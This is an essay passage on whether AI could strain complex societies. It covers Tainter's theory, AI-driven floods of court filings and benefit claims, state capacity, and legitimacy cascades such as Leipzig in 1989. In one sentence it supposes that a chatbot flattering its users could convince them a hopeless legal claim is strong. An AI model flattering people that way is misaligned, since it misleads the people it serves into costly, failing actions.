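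The town might still stay for the state's protection, but the example suggests that better public services may not be enough to hold a society together if the alternatives improve faster.

### Testing the theory

Tainter says a quantitative test on ancient societies is "impossible" because none of them kept detailed enough records. Modern records are better, but there is no agreed way to combine counts of soldiers, tax rules and kinds of job into one measure of complexity. Schunck and colleagues count only administrators, and say evidence about how complexity changes over time is scarce. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader of Tainter's book complains that he uses "complexity" loosely for everything from coal mining to education.

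The benefits of complexity may be even harder to measure than complexity itself. Diocletian's reforms were extremely expensive, but the western empire lasted for more than 170 years after he gave up power. Showing that the reforms gave a poor return requires some idea of how long the empire would have lasted without them.

The theory can also explain almost any outcome after the fact. In his 2006 paper, Tainter describes three ways that long-term problem solving can end. Rome could no longer support its complexity and collapsed. Byzantium simplified and recovered. Modern Europe kept growing more complex and used new resources to sustain it. Each account is plausible, but a theory that allows for collapse, simplification and continued growth rules out very little. It would be more useful if it could predict which outcome to expect.

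One could test it by measuring what governments get for each extra unit of spending, then checking whether those with the lowest returns break down more often after similar shocks. Schunck and colleagues suggest combining models like theirs with statistics on how long states have survived.

Even if the theory is right about diminishing returns, it is not obvious why a society can't stop at the best level of complexity. Tainter replies that new problems keep arriving and dense populations can't scatter to avoid them. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer calls this answer the book's greatest flaw and offers a better one, that some complexity is very hard to undo. A state can abandon a distant province, but people fight to keep benefits they are used to.

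Complexity is hard to undo, but it can be done. In 1978 the US Congress voted to stop regulating air fares and to close the agency that set them, though no invasion or bankruptcy had forced it to. Greer argues in *How Civilizations Fall* that Rome lost complexity in a series of crises, each followed by a period of stability at a simpler level. If that is the normal pattern, a society under strain from AI might have several chances to adapt before it lost most of its complexity.

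### Innovation and the cost of research

A society can also escape diminishing returns by finding new resources or better technology. European armies often grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700, but their wars with one another mostly ended in stalemate. Tainter says European states could sustain this competition because they took wealth from colonies and later burned fossil fuels. He thinks luck played a large part, because those resources had to exist for Europeans to find them.

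He doubts that innovation can rescue societies indefinitely, because research has diminishing returns too. The basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, but most of the diseases that remain are harder to cure. By his measure, which divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, the productivity of US health care fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. The measure is crude, because life expectancy can't double every time spending does, and because it doesn't count the benefits of treatments, such as hip replacements, that improve lives without necessarily lengthening them.

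Drug discovery is better evidence. Sabin Roman cites a hundredfold fall in the efficiency of pharmaceutical research between 1950 and 2010, or a halving about every nine years. Tainter also quotes the economist F. M. Scherer, who observed that if research spending has to grow by 4–5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, everyone will eventually have to be a scientist. For example, if research starts at 3% of an economy that grows by 2% a year, and research spending grows by 4.5% a year, research will take up the entire economy in about 145 years.

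Scherer's warning assumes that research needs people, and AI may be able to do more of it without them. When Sumner used AI to translate Bun in 2026, he estimated that it saved about 99% of the engineering time. If AI made drug discovery a hundred times as efficient, it would reverse the whole decline from 1950 to 2010, and a tenfold improvement would reverse about 30 years of it.

A new drug, however, is much harder to check than a translated program, because a clinical trial takes months or years to show what happens to patients. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but that prediction doesn't show whether a drug that binds to the protein is safe. AI is also making discoveries, such as the flaw in the AI Security Institute's hacking test that nobody had planted. In 2026 its contribution is clearest in fields such as software, where a computer can quickly check the answer.

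How much AI changes Tainter's conclusion depends on whether it keeps improving. He accepts that an innovation can raise returns temporarily, but expects them to fall again once people have used the easiest applications. That would happen if AI made research more efficient only once. But if AI's research ability keeps improving faster than the remaining problems get harder, returns could keep rising. To offset the past decline in the efficiency of drug discovery, AI would have to double research efficiency every nine years, which is slow compared with recent progress in AI.

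AI research could also run into diminishing returns. Sabin Roman lists the rising cost of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, as an example, but rising costs show diminishing returns only if results grow more slowly than costs.

Better research would not automatically make government work better. A new drug, for example, doesn't shorten the tax code or settle a dispute between ministries. But research could help indirectly by making society richer, and a richer society can afford more officials, even if some are unnecessary. On Tainter's theory, the danger would come if AI increased the work of governing faster than the wealth that pays for it.

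## Administrative capacity: when demands outrun the state

A booming economy does little to fund a government whose tax office can't find the money or whose courts can't settle who owes what. AI could therefore push a society past a breaking point, as premise 3 requires, by overloading public offices, even if complexity as a whole were still worthwhile.

### Why a state's abilities depend on one another

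Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, argues that a working state needs to control the use of force, raise and spend money, carry out its policies across its territory, and provide law that people can rely on for years ahead. Spruk writes a state's effectiveness as

*S* = *S*(*C*, *F*, *A*, *L*)

where the letters in brackets stand for coercive, fiscal, administrative and legal capacity. *S* rises with each of them, and improving one helps at least as much when the others are strong as when they are weak. A new court, for example, achieves a lot where police carry out its judgments and very little where nobody does.

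States fail when losing one of these abilities weakens the others. A government can't tax a province it doesn't control. Without the tax, it can't pay officials and judges to work there. If nobody enforces contracts, people invest less and hide more of what they earn, so there is even less to tax. Eventually soldiers and police may look for someone else to pay them.

But a state with very little capacity can also survive for a very long time. Spruk's main example is Palestine, where, on this account, divided leadership and money from abroad have kept the government's capacity low while its foreign recognition grew. Local leaders may gain more from controlling their own areas than from building a shared administration, and aid pays for some of what taxes can't. This theory is about how capacity fails to develop, so it is little help in judging how quickly an established state could lose it.

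### Looking for agentic flooding

Agentic flooding is a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, caused by AI use and large enough to strain the service. To look for cases, Schmitz and colleagues had language models search the web for information on 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, including Estonia, Singapore, Brazil and the United States. The models proposed 2,288 services to investigate.

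A service counted as a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed in a way that fitted this, and an official or a reputable outside source blamed AI for the change. One of the researchers reviewed the results. About one candidate in 27 met all the conditions, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of them (69%), officials said that AI was involved. In the rest, only outside sources did.

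In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text and did everything else by hand. The term "agentic" is therefore somewhat premature, since there is little evidence yet of AI agents filling in forms on government websites by themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in 50%.

Schmitz and colleagues state that their design cannot support causal claims about AI or an estimate of how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases include figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT was released. The search could also have missed many cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a short online form.

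The researchers argue that any other explanation would require officials and journalists in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. This is a fair reason to think AI is behind some of the surges. But officials in different countries read similar news about AI, so their mistakes might not be independent.

### German social courts

Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues add that some letters to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

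A rise of 55% was far from typical. New cases rose by about 16% in Berlin and 9% in Brandenburg, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026), and by 8% in Saxony, according to Medienservice Sachsen. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, people filed 66,308 suits, 9% more than in 2024. But in 2018, years before chatbots could write lawsuits, the state had 89,384, according to the official table, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

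Hesse has the most detailed figures. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026*, an annual report by the state's higher social court (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026), counts 20,330 new cases in the lower courts in 2025, up 19% on the year before. The number of unfinished cases grew by less than 2%, because the same number of judges finished more cases. Ordinary suits took 20.7 months on average, up from 20, while urgent cases took slightly less time.

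The pressure has grown since then. In the first quarter of 2026, Hesse's courts received 46% more cases than a year earlier. Across Germany, urgent court applications in disputes with job centres, which pay unemployment benefits, rose by 125% in the first seven months of the year, while ordinary suits rose by 19%. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) takes these figures from two claimants' groups and a lawyers' association. In an interview, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI-driven urgent cases could block the justice system (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

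The court in Hesse describes long AI-written filings with false claims and references, from people who trust the chatbot's legal opinion more than the judge's. This is good evidence that AI makes cases take more work, but it is less clear that AI also produces more cases. The court itself points to the rising cost of living and changes to benefits, although a major benefits reform took effect only on 1 July, too late to explain most of the rise since January. Sell quotes a claimants' group that blames harsher decisions by job centres. When members of parliament asked about AI-written filings in Germany's other courts, the federal government replied that it had no concrete findings of a current increase, according to a Bundestag document.

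### Suing without a lawyer

The best statistical evidence comes from the United States. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in federal courts between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. People suing without a lawyer brought 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year after it. This steady rise looks more like people gradually adopting a new tool than like a single disruption.

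However, the total number of cases rose by only 2.9% in an average quarter, because cases brought through lawyers fell slightly. The main change was that self-represented cases made up a larger share of the total. How much this added to the courts' work depends on how long a self-represented case takes, which the study did not measure.

Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of later complaints with high scores and subtracted the share of earlier ones that scored equally high. Among complaints written freely rather than on a court's standard form, this left 13.9% of the later ones as probable AI writing.

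The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs in both groups won so rarely that the difference in win rates was not statistically significant. A chatbot may make a complaint sound more professional without adding the specific facts a judge needs. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and a chatbot that flatters its users could convince them that a hopeless claim is strong. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

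Nobody observed which plaintiffs used AI, so there is also no proof that it caused the rise in self-representation. Self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423, and the increase makes up about 35% of the later figure. The share of complaints flagged for AI-written text looks too small to account for the whole increase, even if none of the flagged plaintiffs would have sued without AI. But the text sample covers only two broad kinds of case, and the score misses people who used a chatbot for research and then wrote in their own words.

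Some of the additional filings may also be beneficial. Nearly 80% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so serial litigants can't explain most of them. If newcomers win as often as other filers, more people with good claims will get a remedy.

### How a small surge can cause a long wait

The effect of extra requests depends heavily on how much spare capacity an office has. Imagine a permit office with a single queue that can process 1,000 short applications a week on average. Applications arrive at random and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time an application spends in the system, in weeks, is

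time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 900 arrivals a week, the answer is 1/100 of a week. With 980 it is 1/20, five times as long, although the office has less than 9% more work. People wait even though the office could handle everybody, because applications arrive in bunches. Staff can't save spare time from a quiet hour for a busy one, and an office with little slack takes a long time to clear each bunch.

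If 1,080 applications arrive every week, the average wait keeps rising, because the backlog grows by 80 a week, or more than 4,000 a year, as long as nothing else changes.

Longer applications can be even worse for an office than more applications, because they reduce the number it can process. If each application takes 10% more work, an office that could process 1,000 a week can process only about 909.

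| Situation | Capacity per week | Arrivals per week | Average time, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 900 | 1 |
| More applications | 1,000 | 980 | 5 times as long |
| Applications take 10% more work | 909 | 900 | 11 times as long |
| More applications and 8% more capacity | 1,080 | 980 | 1 |
| Too many applications | 1,000 | 1,080 | Grows without limit |

The fourth row is encouraging because it shows that, near the limit, a modest increase in capacity shortens the wait as sharply as a modest surge in demand lengthens it.

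Real offices don't follow the formula exactly. A court case lasts months mainly because people have to gather evidence and answer each other, and some applicants give up when the wait is too long. But it still matters how arrivals compare with capacity. Hesse's social courts finished about 4,960 cases a quarter in 2025 and received 6,138 in the first quarter of 2026. If both rates continued, the backlog would grow by almost 1,200 cases a quarter, or about 18% in a year.

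Hesse has had a bigger surge before. New cases jumped from 22,402 in 2017 to 27,879 in 2018, when health-insurance disputes more than doubled. The courts then increased the number of cases they completed to 25,802 in 2019, which would be enough to keep up with new cases in early 2026 if those cases were no harder. Still, the backlog didn't fall below its 2017 level until the end of 2022, four years after the jump.

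### Fees, identity checks, redesign and AI

Governments had responded to the suspected flooding in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), for example to spot fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 cases (17%) they made requests harder to submit. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Officials redesigned the service in 13 cases (15%), but only in small ways.

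Schmitz and colleagues recommend identity checks but do not count them separately. An office that knows who is writing can limit how many requests each person makes, fill in details it already holds, and act against one person without shutting out everyone else. beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports that a Berlin court acted against a man who had sent over 180,000 pages through the justice system's online mailbox, at about 800 pages a day. Identity checks would help less against thousands of people who each send one very long letter.

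The researchers conclude that flooding does not pose a severe operational risk. Governments can quickly introduce fees and limits, which have stopped earlier surges such as mass campaigns of public comments. The researchers base this on precedent, since nobody measured how well the responses in the 84 cases worked. The conclusion seems safest for consultations and information requests. Courts have less freedom to turn people away, and a German judges' association (NRV, 2026) points out that judges have to examine AI-written arguments carefully too.

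These measures make access to the courts unequal. Germany's state justice ministers called in November 2026 for action against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz reported. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) reports that Saxony's minister is also considering a fee for suits, and mentions complaints of up to 300 pages. Most people can currently use the social courts for free. The higher court in Hesse argues that this encourages hopeless cases, and says that other German courts charge fees but offer legal aid to people who can't pay.

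Suppose the fee is €100 and two people each claim €1,000. One has a 5% chance of winning, so the claim is worth about €50 to them and the fee rightly puts them off. The other has a 50% chance, so their claim is worth about €500, but they can't pay the fee because the job centre has stopped the benefits they are suing to recover. Legal aid could solve this, but people have to apply for it, and a chatbot can write that application too.

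A fee might not stop the surge. US federal courts already charge one, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Because filings also rose, the number of these plaintiffs without a waiver grew from about 2,400 to 4,100 a quarter.

Officials could also reduce demand by making fewer mistakes. People filed about half a million objections to German job-centre decisions in 2025. According to figures Sell cites, between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded at least partly, and about half of those succeeded because of official errors or omissions. If these shares apply to all objections, better decisions could have prevented at least 60,000 of them without making it harder for anyone to object. The judges' association suggests a digital service that helps people make their claims. This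 would presumably produce shorter and clearer filings, but large redesigns often take years and need new laws.

Using AI is the response most likely to let governments keep up with the demands AI creates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a US air-quality rule that took three years to change a single number, partly because officials had to process 700,000 comments. AI could help officials sort the comments, and help judges and the public check how officials handled them. US agencies have already reported 3,611 uses of AI, but this count doesn't measure how much work they save. The US government is also cutting its expert staff, so some of the AI may replace lost capacity instead of adding to it. Many countries' laws also restrict automated decisions.

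Cohen-Sasson expects litigants to adopt AI faster than courts can, because a court has to buy it, test it and meet ethical rules. This supports the argument for collapse, but only while the lag lasts. An office two years behind could function very badly for two years and then catch up.

### Is tax collection exposed too?

A surge in requests to the tax office would matter more than one at the social courts, because taxes fund the rest of government. Schmitz and colleagues put tax returns among the services most at risk in the near term. A successful claim is worth money, and difficult paperwork used to deter people from making one. In the Netherlands, AI has apparently added to objections to property tax valuations, and lawmakers have stopped middlemen from collecting fees on some types of objection. In US federal tax cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer has risen by 4.67 percentage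 points since ChatGPT's release.

But tax collection has some protection that courts lack. Taxpayers normally file one return a year, mostly by filling in boxes, so AI can't multiply returns as it can multiply letters. Employers also deduct tax from wages, so the government has the money before any dispute begins. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue through employers and shops and 20% from people who work out their own tax. If AI-written objections delayed a quarter of that 20%, the government would be short 5% of its revenue that year but collect much of it later.

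Accurate claims could be a bigger problem than false ones. Governments often budget on the assumption that many people won't claim everything the law allows. If 60% of those entitled to a benefit claim it and AI raises this to 90%, the benefit costs 50% more, even without fraud or a backlog. The same applies to tax deductions. This would be good for the people who had been missing out, but the government would have to raise taxes, borrow, or cut what it had promised. Automating the tax office wouldn't help, because it would only process valid claims faster.

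Hammond's forecast of overloaded agencies and falling revenue in 2032–35 combines two problems that need different remedies. Agencies can clear a backlog by adding processing capacity, but closing a budget shortfall takes a political decision, which is harder to reach if AI has also made large groups worse at agreeing.

### What separates a strained office from a failing state

Spruk argues that many weak states remain states in a robust sense because one authority still controls the use of force, taxes still come in and the administration keeps running. By this standard, a two-year court backlog is a minor failure for the state, though a serious one for the people waiting. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for more money in the 84 suspected cases of flooding, and they call the effects so far moderate.

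A state with working finances can also relieve an overloaded office by adding or reassigning staff. New cases in Bavaria's administrative courts rose from 30,388 in 2022 to 57,792 in 2025, a much larger rise than most that courts have blamed on AI. In an answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, the government said the courts were well prepared because Bavaria had increased their staff by about 60% since 2016. In Brandenburg, three social-court judges spent 14 months helping administrative courts with a peak in asylum cases, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg.

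Lending judges works only while some courts can spare them, and Brandenburg's social courts have since had a surge of their own. AI could raise demand on courts, benefit offices and tax offices at the same time. Strain in many places at once is therefore a better warning sign than a record backlog in one place.

The most dangerous strain is the kind that reduces the money available to relieve it. Suppose that every 1% fall in revenue forces cuts in tax enforcement, which reduce revenue by a further *g*%. An initial fall of *x*% then grows to

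*x* / (1 − *g*)

per cent, as long as *g* is less than 1. If revenue first falls by 4%, the total loss is about 5% when *g* is 0.25 and 16% when *g* is 0.75. At 1 or above, each round of losses is at least as large as the one before, and revenue keeps falling until something interrupts the process.

Nobody has measured *g* for a surge in AI-assisted claims. In a rich country it is probably small, because the government can borrow to keep its auditors and most tax arrives through employers. A government that can't borrow, and depends on inspectors visiting traders in person, has much less protection. It may also lose revenue if long waits and bad decisions make people less willing to pay tax.

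## Legitimacy: when people stop expecting others to obey

People pay their taxes partly because they think the government has a right to the money and partly because they expect others to pay. Both beliefs can weaken, usually at very different speeds.

The sociologist Max Weber traced legitimacy, the belief that an authority has a right to be obeyed, to three sources: tradition, a leader's personal appeal, and rules that people accept as lawful. Elected governments rely mostly on the third. The political scientist Margaret Levi later described obedience as more of a bargain, in which taxpayers comply as long as leaders keep their promises and other taxpayers pay their share.

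Expecting others to obey a government is separate from approving of it. People may obey a government they despise because everybody else seems to, or stop paying tax to one they admire because nobody else pays. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that the governed always outnumber their governors, so even a tyrant depends on opinion. An officer can have a disobedient soldier shot only if the other soldiers follow the order.

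People's beliefs about who has a right to rule usually take many years to form, but within an evening, the sight of a crowd outside can change whether they expect others to obey.

### A hundred protesters

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. The same model applies to a protest. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. One person will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are protesting.

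If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts protesting. But nobody will join a single protester, so the protest ends with one person.

More generally, if *n* people are protesting and *F*(*n*) people have thresholds of *n* or less, the protest grows to *F*(*n*). It stops growing when *F*(*n*) = *n*. In the first crowd, *F*(*n*) is always one more than *n* until everyone has joined. In the second, *F*(1) = 1, so the protest stops at one person.

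The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so an opinion poll would find almost no difference between them. Yet a newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer people's views from what a crowd does.

Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small differences in people's thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces this sensitivity. In the second crowd, someone with a threshold of 2 might join early because they are especially angry that day, and the protest would carry on. One small gap in thresholds is therefore unlikely to hold back a large, discontented public for long.

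### Why rulers don't see it coming

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that these thresholds come from how people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against their discomfort at hiding what they think. In his account, people mostly ignore whether their own stance will change the government, since one person's stance rarely does.

Supporting a small opposition is dangerous, so people who hate the government may praise it in public. Kuran calls this preference falsification. As the opposition grows, supporting it gets safer. Those who privately dislike the government most tend to switch sides first, and its firmest supporters last.

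This makes a government's weakness very hard to see, even for people with a lot at stake. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, 16 months before he fled the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted it would succeed. As late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917, weeks before Russia's revolution began, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see it.

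Kuran's theory explains why revolutions surprise people, but it is not much help in predicting them. A quiet country may have a popular government or a frightened population, and the two look similar from outside. After a revolution, people stop hiding their grievances, so evidence can be found for almost any explanation of it.

### Leipzig and Moscow

East Germany in 1989 fits the threshold model well. A few thousand people joined the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in late September. On 9 October about 70,000 marched, and the security forces, who had prepared to use violence, held back. Hundreds of thousands were marching by the end of the month, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

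*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, a study by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, covers 42 of these demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. Lohmann argues that the protests revealed what people had hidden about how bad the regime was, and that the regime could not survive once everyone knew. The size of a crowd mattered less than whether it was bigger than people had expected. Moderate citizens had more influence than known extremists, because onlookers learned little from seeing extremists protest.

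But thresholds don't explain why this happened in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue the governments of eastern Europe, which made protest less dangerous for everyone at once. By October, Poland had a non-communist prime minister and Hungary had opened its border to Austria. Each success made the next country's protesters more confident.

The Soviet Union itself shows how fast expectations can change. In a March 1991 referendum, about three-quarters of voters in the nine participating republics voted to keep a reformed union, including about 70% of those in Ukraine. In August, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers refused to storm the Russian parliament for them. In December, more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. The two referendums asked different questions, but opinions about the union probably did not change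 that much in nine months. The coup had shown that the centre could no longer enforce its orders.

Officials as well as voters abandoned the Soviet Union. In 1991, the republics withheld much of the tax they owed the union. The political scientist Steven Solnick compared the behaviour of Soviet officials to a bank run, because those who saw others taking state property had reason to take some before it was gone.

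Most people who stopped obeying the union started obeying a republic that already had a government, which is partly why so much everyday organisation survived. People who switch from one authority to another are still coordinating, so a legitimacy crisis is most dangerous when no rival authority is ready to take over.

### Why the strongest ruler may be the most fragile

Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given. *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models how a state might gradually bring its own factions closer to rebellion.

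In the basic model, every faction produces the same amount. A faction can cooperate, which means putting what it produces into a common pool, or defect. Cooperators divide the pool according to their political power, so each receives

pool × own power / total power of cooperators

A defector keeps what it produced, minus a penalty for rebelling. Factions that receive more become more powerful, so inequality of power grows as long as all factions cooperate. Defecting raises a faction's political standing, which reduces the inequality over time.

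Suppose ten factions each produce 10 units, and a faction that rebels loses 2 of them and keeps 8. The weakest faction has 7.9% of the power and receives 7.9 units, so it rebels. It had been contributing more than it received, so its departure leaves slightly less for everyone else. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens next at two stages in the state's history.

| | Earlier | Later |
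|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of power | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Share of each of the other eight factions | 9% | 8.1% |
| Units each of the eight receives before the rebellion | 9 | 8.1 |
| Units each would receive after it | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| What the eight do | Stay | Rebel |

At the later stage the leader is richer and more powerful than ever, and could pay for a war or a palace. But the other factions gain only slightly from cooperating, so if one leaves, the rest follow, and the leader's income falls from 27.3 units to 10. Lawson and Oak therefore expect a state to be least stable when its leadership is most powerful.

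Failed rebellions can also make later ones more likely to succeed, because the weaker factions that stayed loyal lose the most. After a collapse, power gradually evens out among the factions until cooperation is worthwhile again, and the state then re-forms almost as quickly as it fell.

Harsher punishment only delays the collapse. If the penalty for rebelling were 5 units instead of 2, the other nine factions would stay until their shares fell to about 5% each. The leader would then have about 55% of the power, more than when the collapse comes under the lighter penalty.

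Lawson and Oak changed their model's assumptions to see whether the result held (a sensitivity analysis), because historians have not compiled suitable figures for fitting the model to data. They varied the number of factions and the penalty, gave factions unequal resources, made some decisions random, and made rebellion depend on distance from the capital. The pattern held under small changes. Moderate randomness occasionally replaced the leader and made collapses irregular, while a lot of randomness stopped factions from forming a state or deserting it together.

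The result holds for more than one set of numbers, but that is not evidence that real states work this way. The model assumes that cooperation makes power more unequal. Lawson and Oak chose their historical examples, such as Rome under the emperor Commodus, because they fit the model, and they acknowledge that rival theories could cite the same cases.

Real rulers also have options that the model leaves out, such as defeating rebels one at a time or limiting their own power. When Lawson and Oak let two factions plan ahead, factions willing to take turns as leader did better than factions that would cooperate only if they led. They compare the factions that take turns to democratic parties. If the comparison holds, elections may let a country relieve the pressure without a collapse.

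### The political stress index

Jack Goldstone, a sociologist, and Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, have tried to measure how close a country is to a political crisis. Their index multiplies three kinds of strain:

political stress = popular distress × elite competition × fiscal distress

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, calculate each part as follows:

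- Popular distress rises when typical wages fall relative to output per person, when more people live in cities, and when more of the population is in its twenties.
- Elite competition rises when elite incomes fall relative to output per person, and when there are more members of the elite for each government job.
- Fiscal distress is public debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

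The index multiplies its three parts, so problems raise it much more when they occur together than when they occur alone. If all three rise by half, the index more than triples. If the share of people who trust the government falls from 60% to 20%, distrust doubles, and so does the index.

Goldstone first used this approach in the 1980s to explain the seventeenth-century English Revolution. In a review of Turchin's book *End Times*, Goldstone reports Turchin's finding that the pattern led to a convulsive breakdown, such as a revolution or civil war, in 75% of past cases.

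In 2010 Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast and found that demonstrations and riots in the United States had increased about tenfold. Shortly before the 2020 US election, Goldstone and Turchin warned in *Welcome To The ‘Turbulent Twenties’* that worse probably lay ahead. They expected almost any election result to bring protests on a scale not seen this century.

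In January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the presidential election result, but Congress certified it that night. The losing side's supporters caused no comparable disruption after the 2026 midterms. So far, the forecast has predicted unrest better than it has predicted state breakdown.

*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) argues that even the index's apparent success is misleading. Turchin and Korotayev had calculated elite numbers and incomes from wages instead of measuring them, and their calculated elite incomes fell steeply after about 1987. When Georgescu used US household data, in which elite incomes kept rising, the index stayed flat. The remaining variables explained only about 18% of the variation in demonstrations.

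The theory also holds that relative wages fall because there are too many workers. Georgescu cites research in which automation accounts for 63% of the variation in US wage changes between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for about 11%. Georgescu accepts that the theory has support for pre-industrial societies.

Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found 35 works on the theory, but only two set out to test it. One was Georgescu's, and the other was Turchin and Korotayev's check of their own forecast.

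That check also counted peaceful demonstrations of at least 100 people. These can be a sign of anger, but people who march to demand a new law usually expect the government to pass it and everyone else to obey it. The index may therefore track discontent without being much of a guide to whether people will stop obeying.

### Well-run states that fell hard

In *Moral Collapse and State Failure*, Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020) compared 30 premodern states and scored each on how well it treated its people: whether it provided public services, listened to complaints, taxed fairly, punished corruption and limited its rulers' power.

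The better-run states had fewer tax revolts and succession crises than the authoritarian ones. But they lasted only slightly longer, an average of 166 years compared with 152, and the difference is not statistically significant. When they fell, most of them suffered widespread losses of population, trade and farming, while the authoritarian states tended to fall with less damage.

Blanton and colleagues explain this through taxes. A ruler who lives off royal estates or plunder can still pay the army after losing the public's respect, but a government that relies on ordinary taxpayers needs them to believe it is meeting its obligations to them. If its leaders openly break those obligations, people pay less, services get worse, and people have even less reason to pay. Well-run states had also built roads and markets that connected distant regions, so more people depended on the state to maintain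 those connections.

They give four examples. Ming emperors neglected their duties and sought personal wealth. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb abandoned his predecessors' religious tolerance and taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims. Commodus preferred fighting as a gladiator to governing Rome. In the 1620s, the Venetian authorities failed to remove a head of state whose family had openly broken the rules, even though the republic had a working impeachment process.

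The evidence that bad leadership caused these collapses is weak. The comparison of severe and mild collapses covers only 19 states. Venice survived for about 170 years after the scandal, and it also lost much of its trade to Atlantic routes. The western Roman Empire outlived Commodus by almost three centuries. Bad leadership may have started the decline of both states, but it did not produce a sudden desertion like that of 1989.

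### Fake crowds and hidden discontent

AI could interfere with the signals people use to judge what others will do. In Granovetter's second crowd, the protest stopped at one person. If AI added one convincing fake protester, people would see two protesters, so those with a threshold of 2 would join, and soon all 100 would be protesting.

Suspicion would have the opposite effect. If everyone in the first crowd assumed that half the protesters they saw were fake, the person with a threshold of 1 would see one protester, count them as half, and stay at home. The protest would end there, even if nobody had faked anything. Swarms of AI accounts could therefore start a cascade if people believed them, but they could also protect an unpopular government if people stopped trusting that real protesters were real.

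The effect should be strongest online, where faking a petition takes only a list of names. Anyone walking past a town square can see whether a crowd is really there. If people know this, they may pay less attention to online support and more to physical turnout. That would make organising slower and riskier, but not impossible.

Surveillance could also prevent a cascade. In the first crowd, arresting the one person willing to protest alone is enough to keep the other 99 at home. AI that reads everyone's messages might help a government find such people. But if citizens know their messages are being read, they will hide their opinions more carefully, which makes the government's information less reliable. Kuran's theory then predicts a longer calm and a more sudden collapse. East Germany's secret police watched a great many people, and the regime still fell within weeks.

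AI might change that result by replacing the people who carry out orders. The Leipzig march succeeded partly because armed men held back, and the Moscow coup failed partly because officers refused to attack. Kulveit and colleagues worry about automated forces, which would not refuse. A government with such forces might survive even after almost everybody had stopped believing in it and expected others to disobey.

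### Unemployed graduates and public services

In Goldstone and Turchin's theory, educated people who can't get the positions they expected are particularly important because they have the skills to organise opposition. Georgescu found that US elite incomes rose in recent decades, partly because computers replaced routine work and increased demand for expertise. AI can also do the work of lawyers, programmers and analysts. If it drove down their incomes, elite competition might finally rise as the theory predicts.

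Suppose AI cut both elite incomes and typical wages by 20% relative to output per person, and lost tax revenue raised public debt by 20% relative to the economy. All else equal, the index would rise by a factor of 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.2, or almost 1.9.

But the same formula can give odd results when an economy grows quickly. If AI doubled output per person while wages and public debt stayed the same, relative wages would halve, which would double the formula's measure of popular distress. Debt would also halve as a share of the economy, cancelling the increase in the overall index. The index can't show whether people would feel as secure as before. That would depend a lot on whether they saw others getting rich from AI while their own lives didn't improve.

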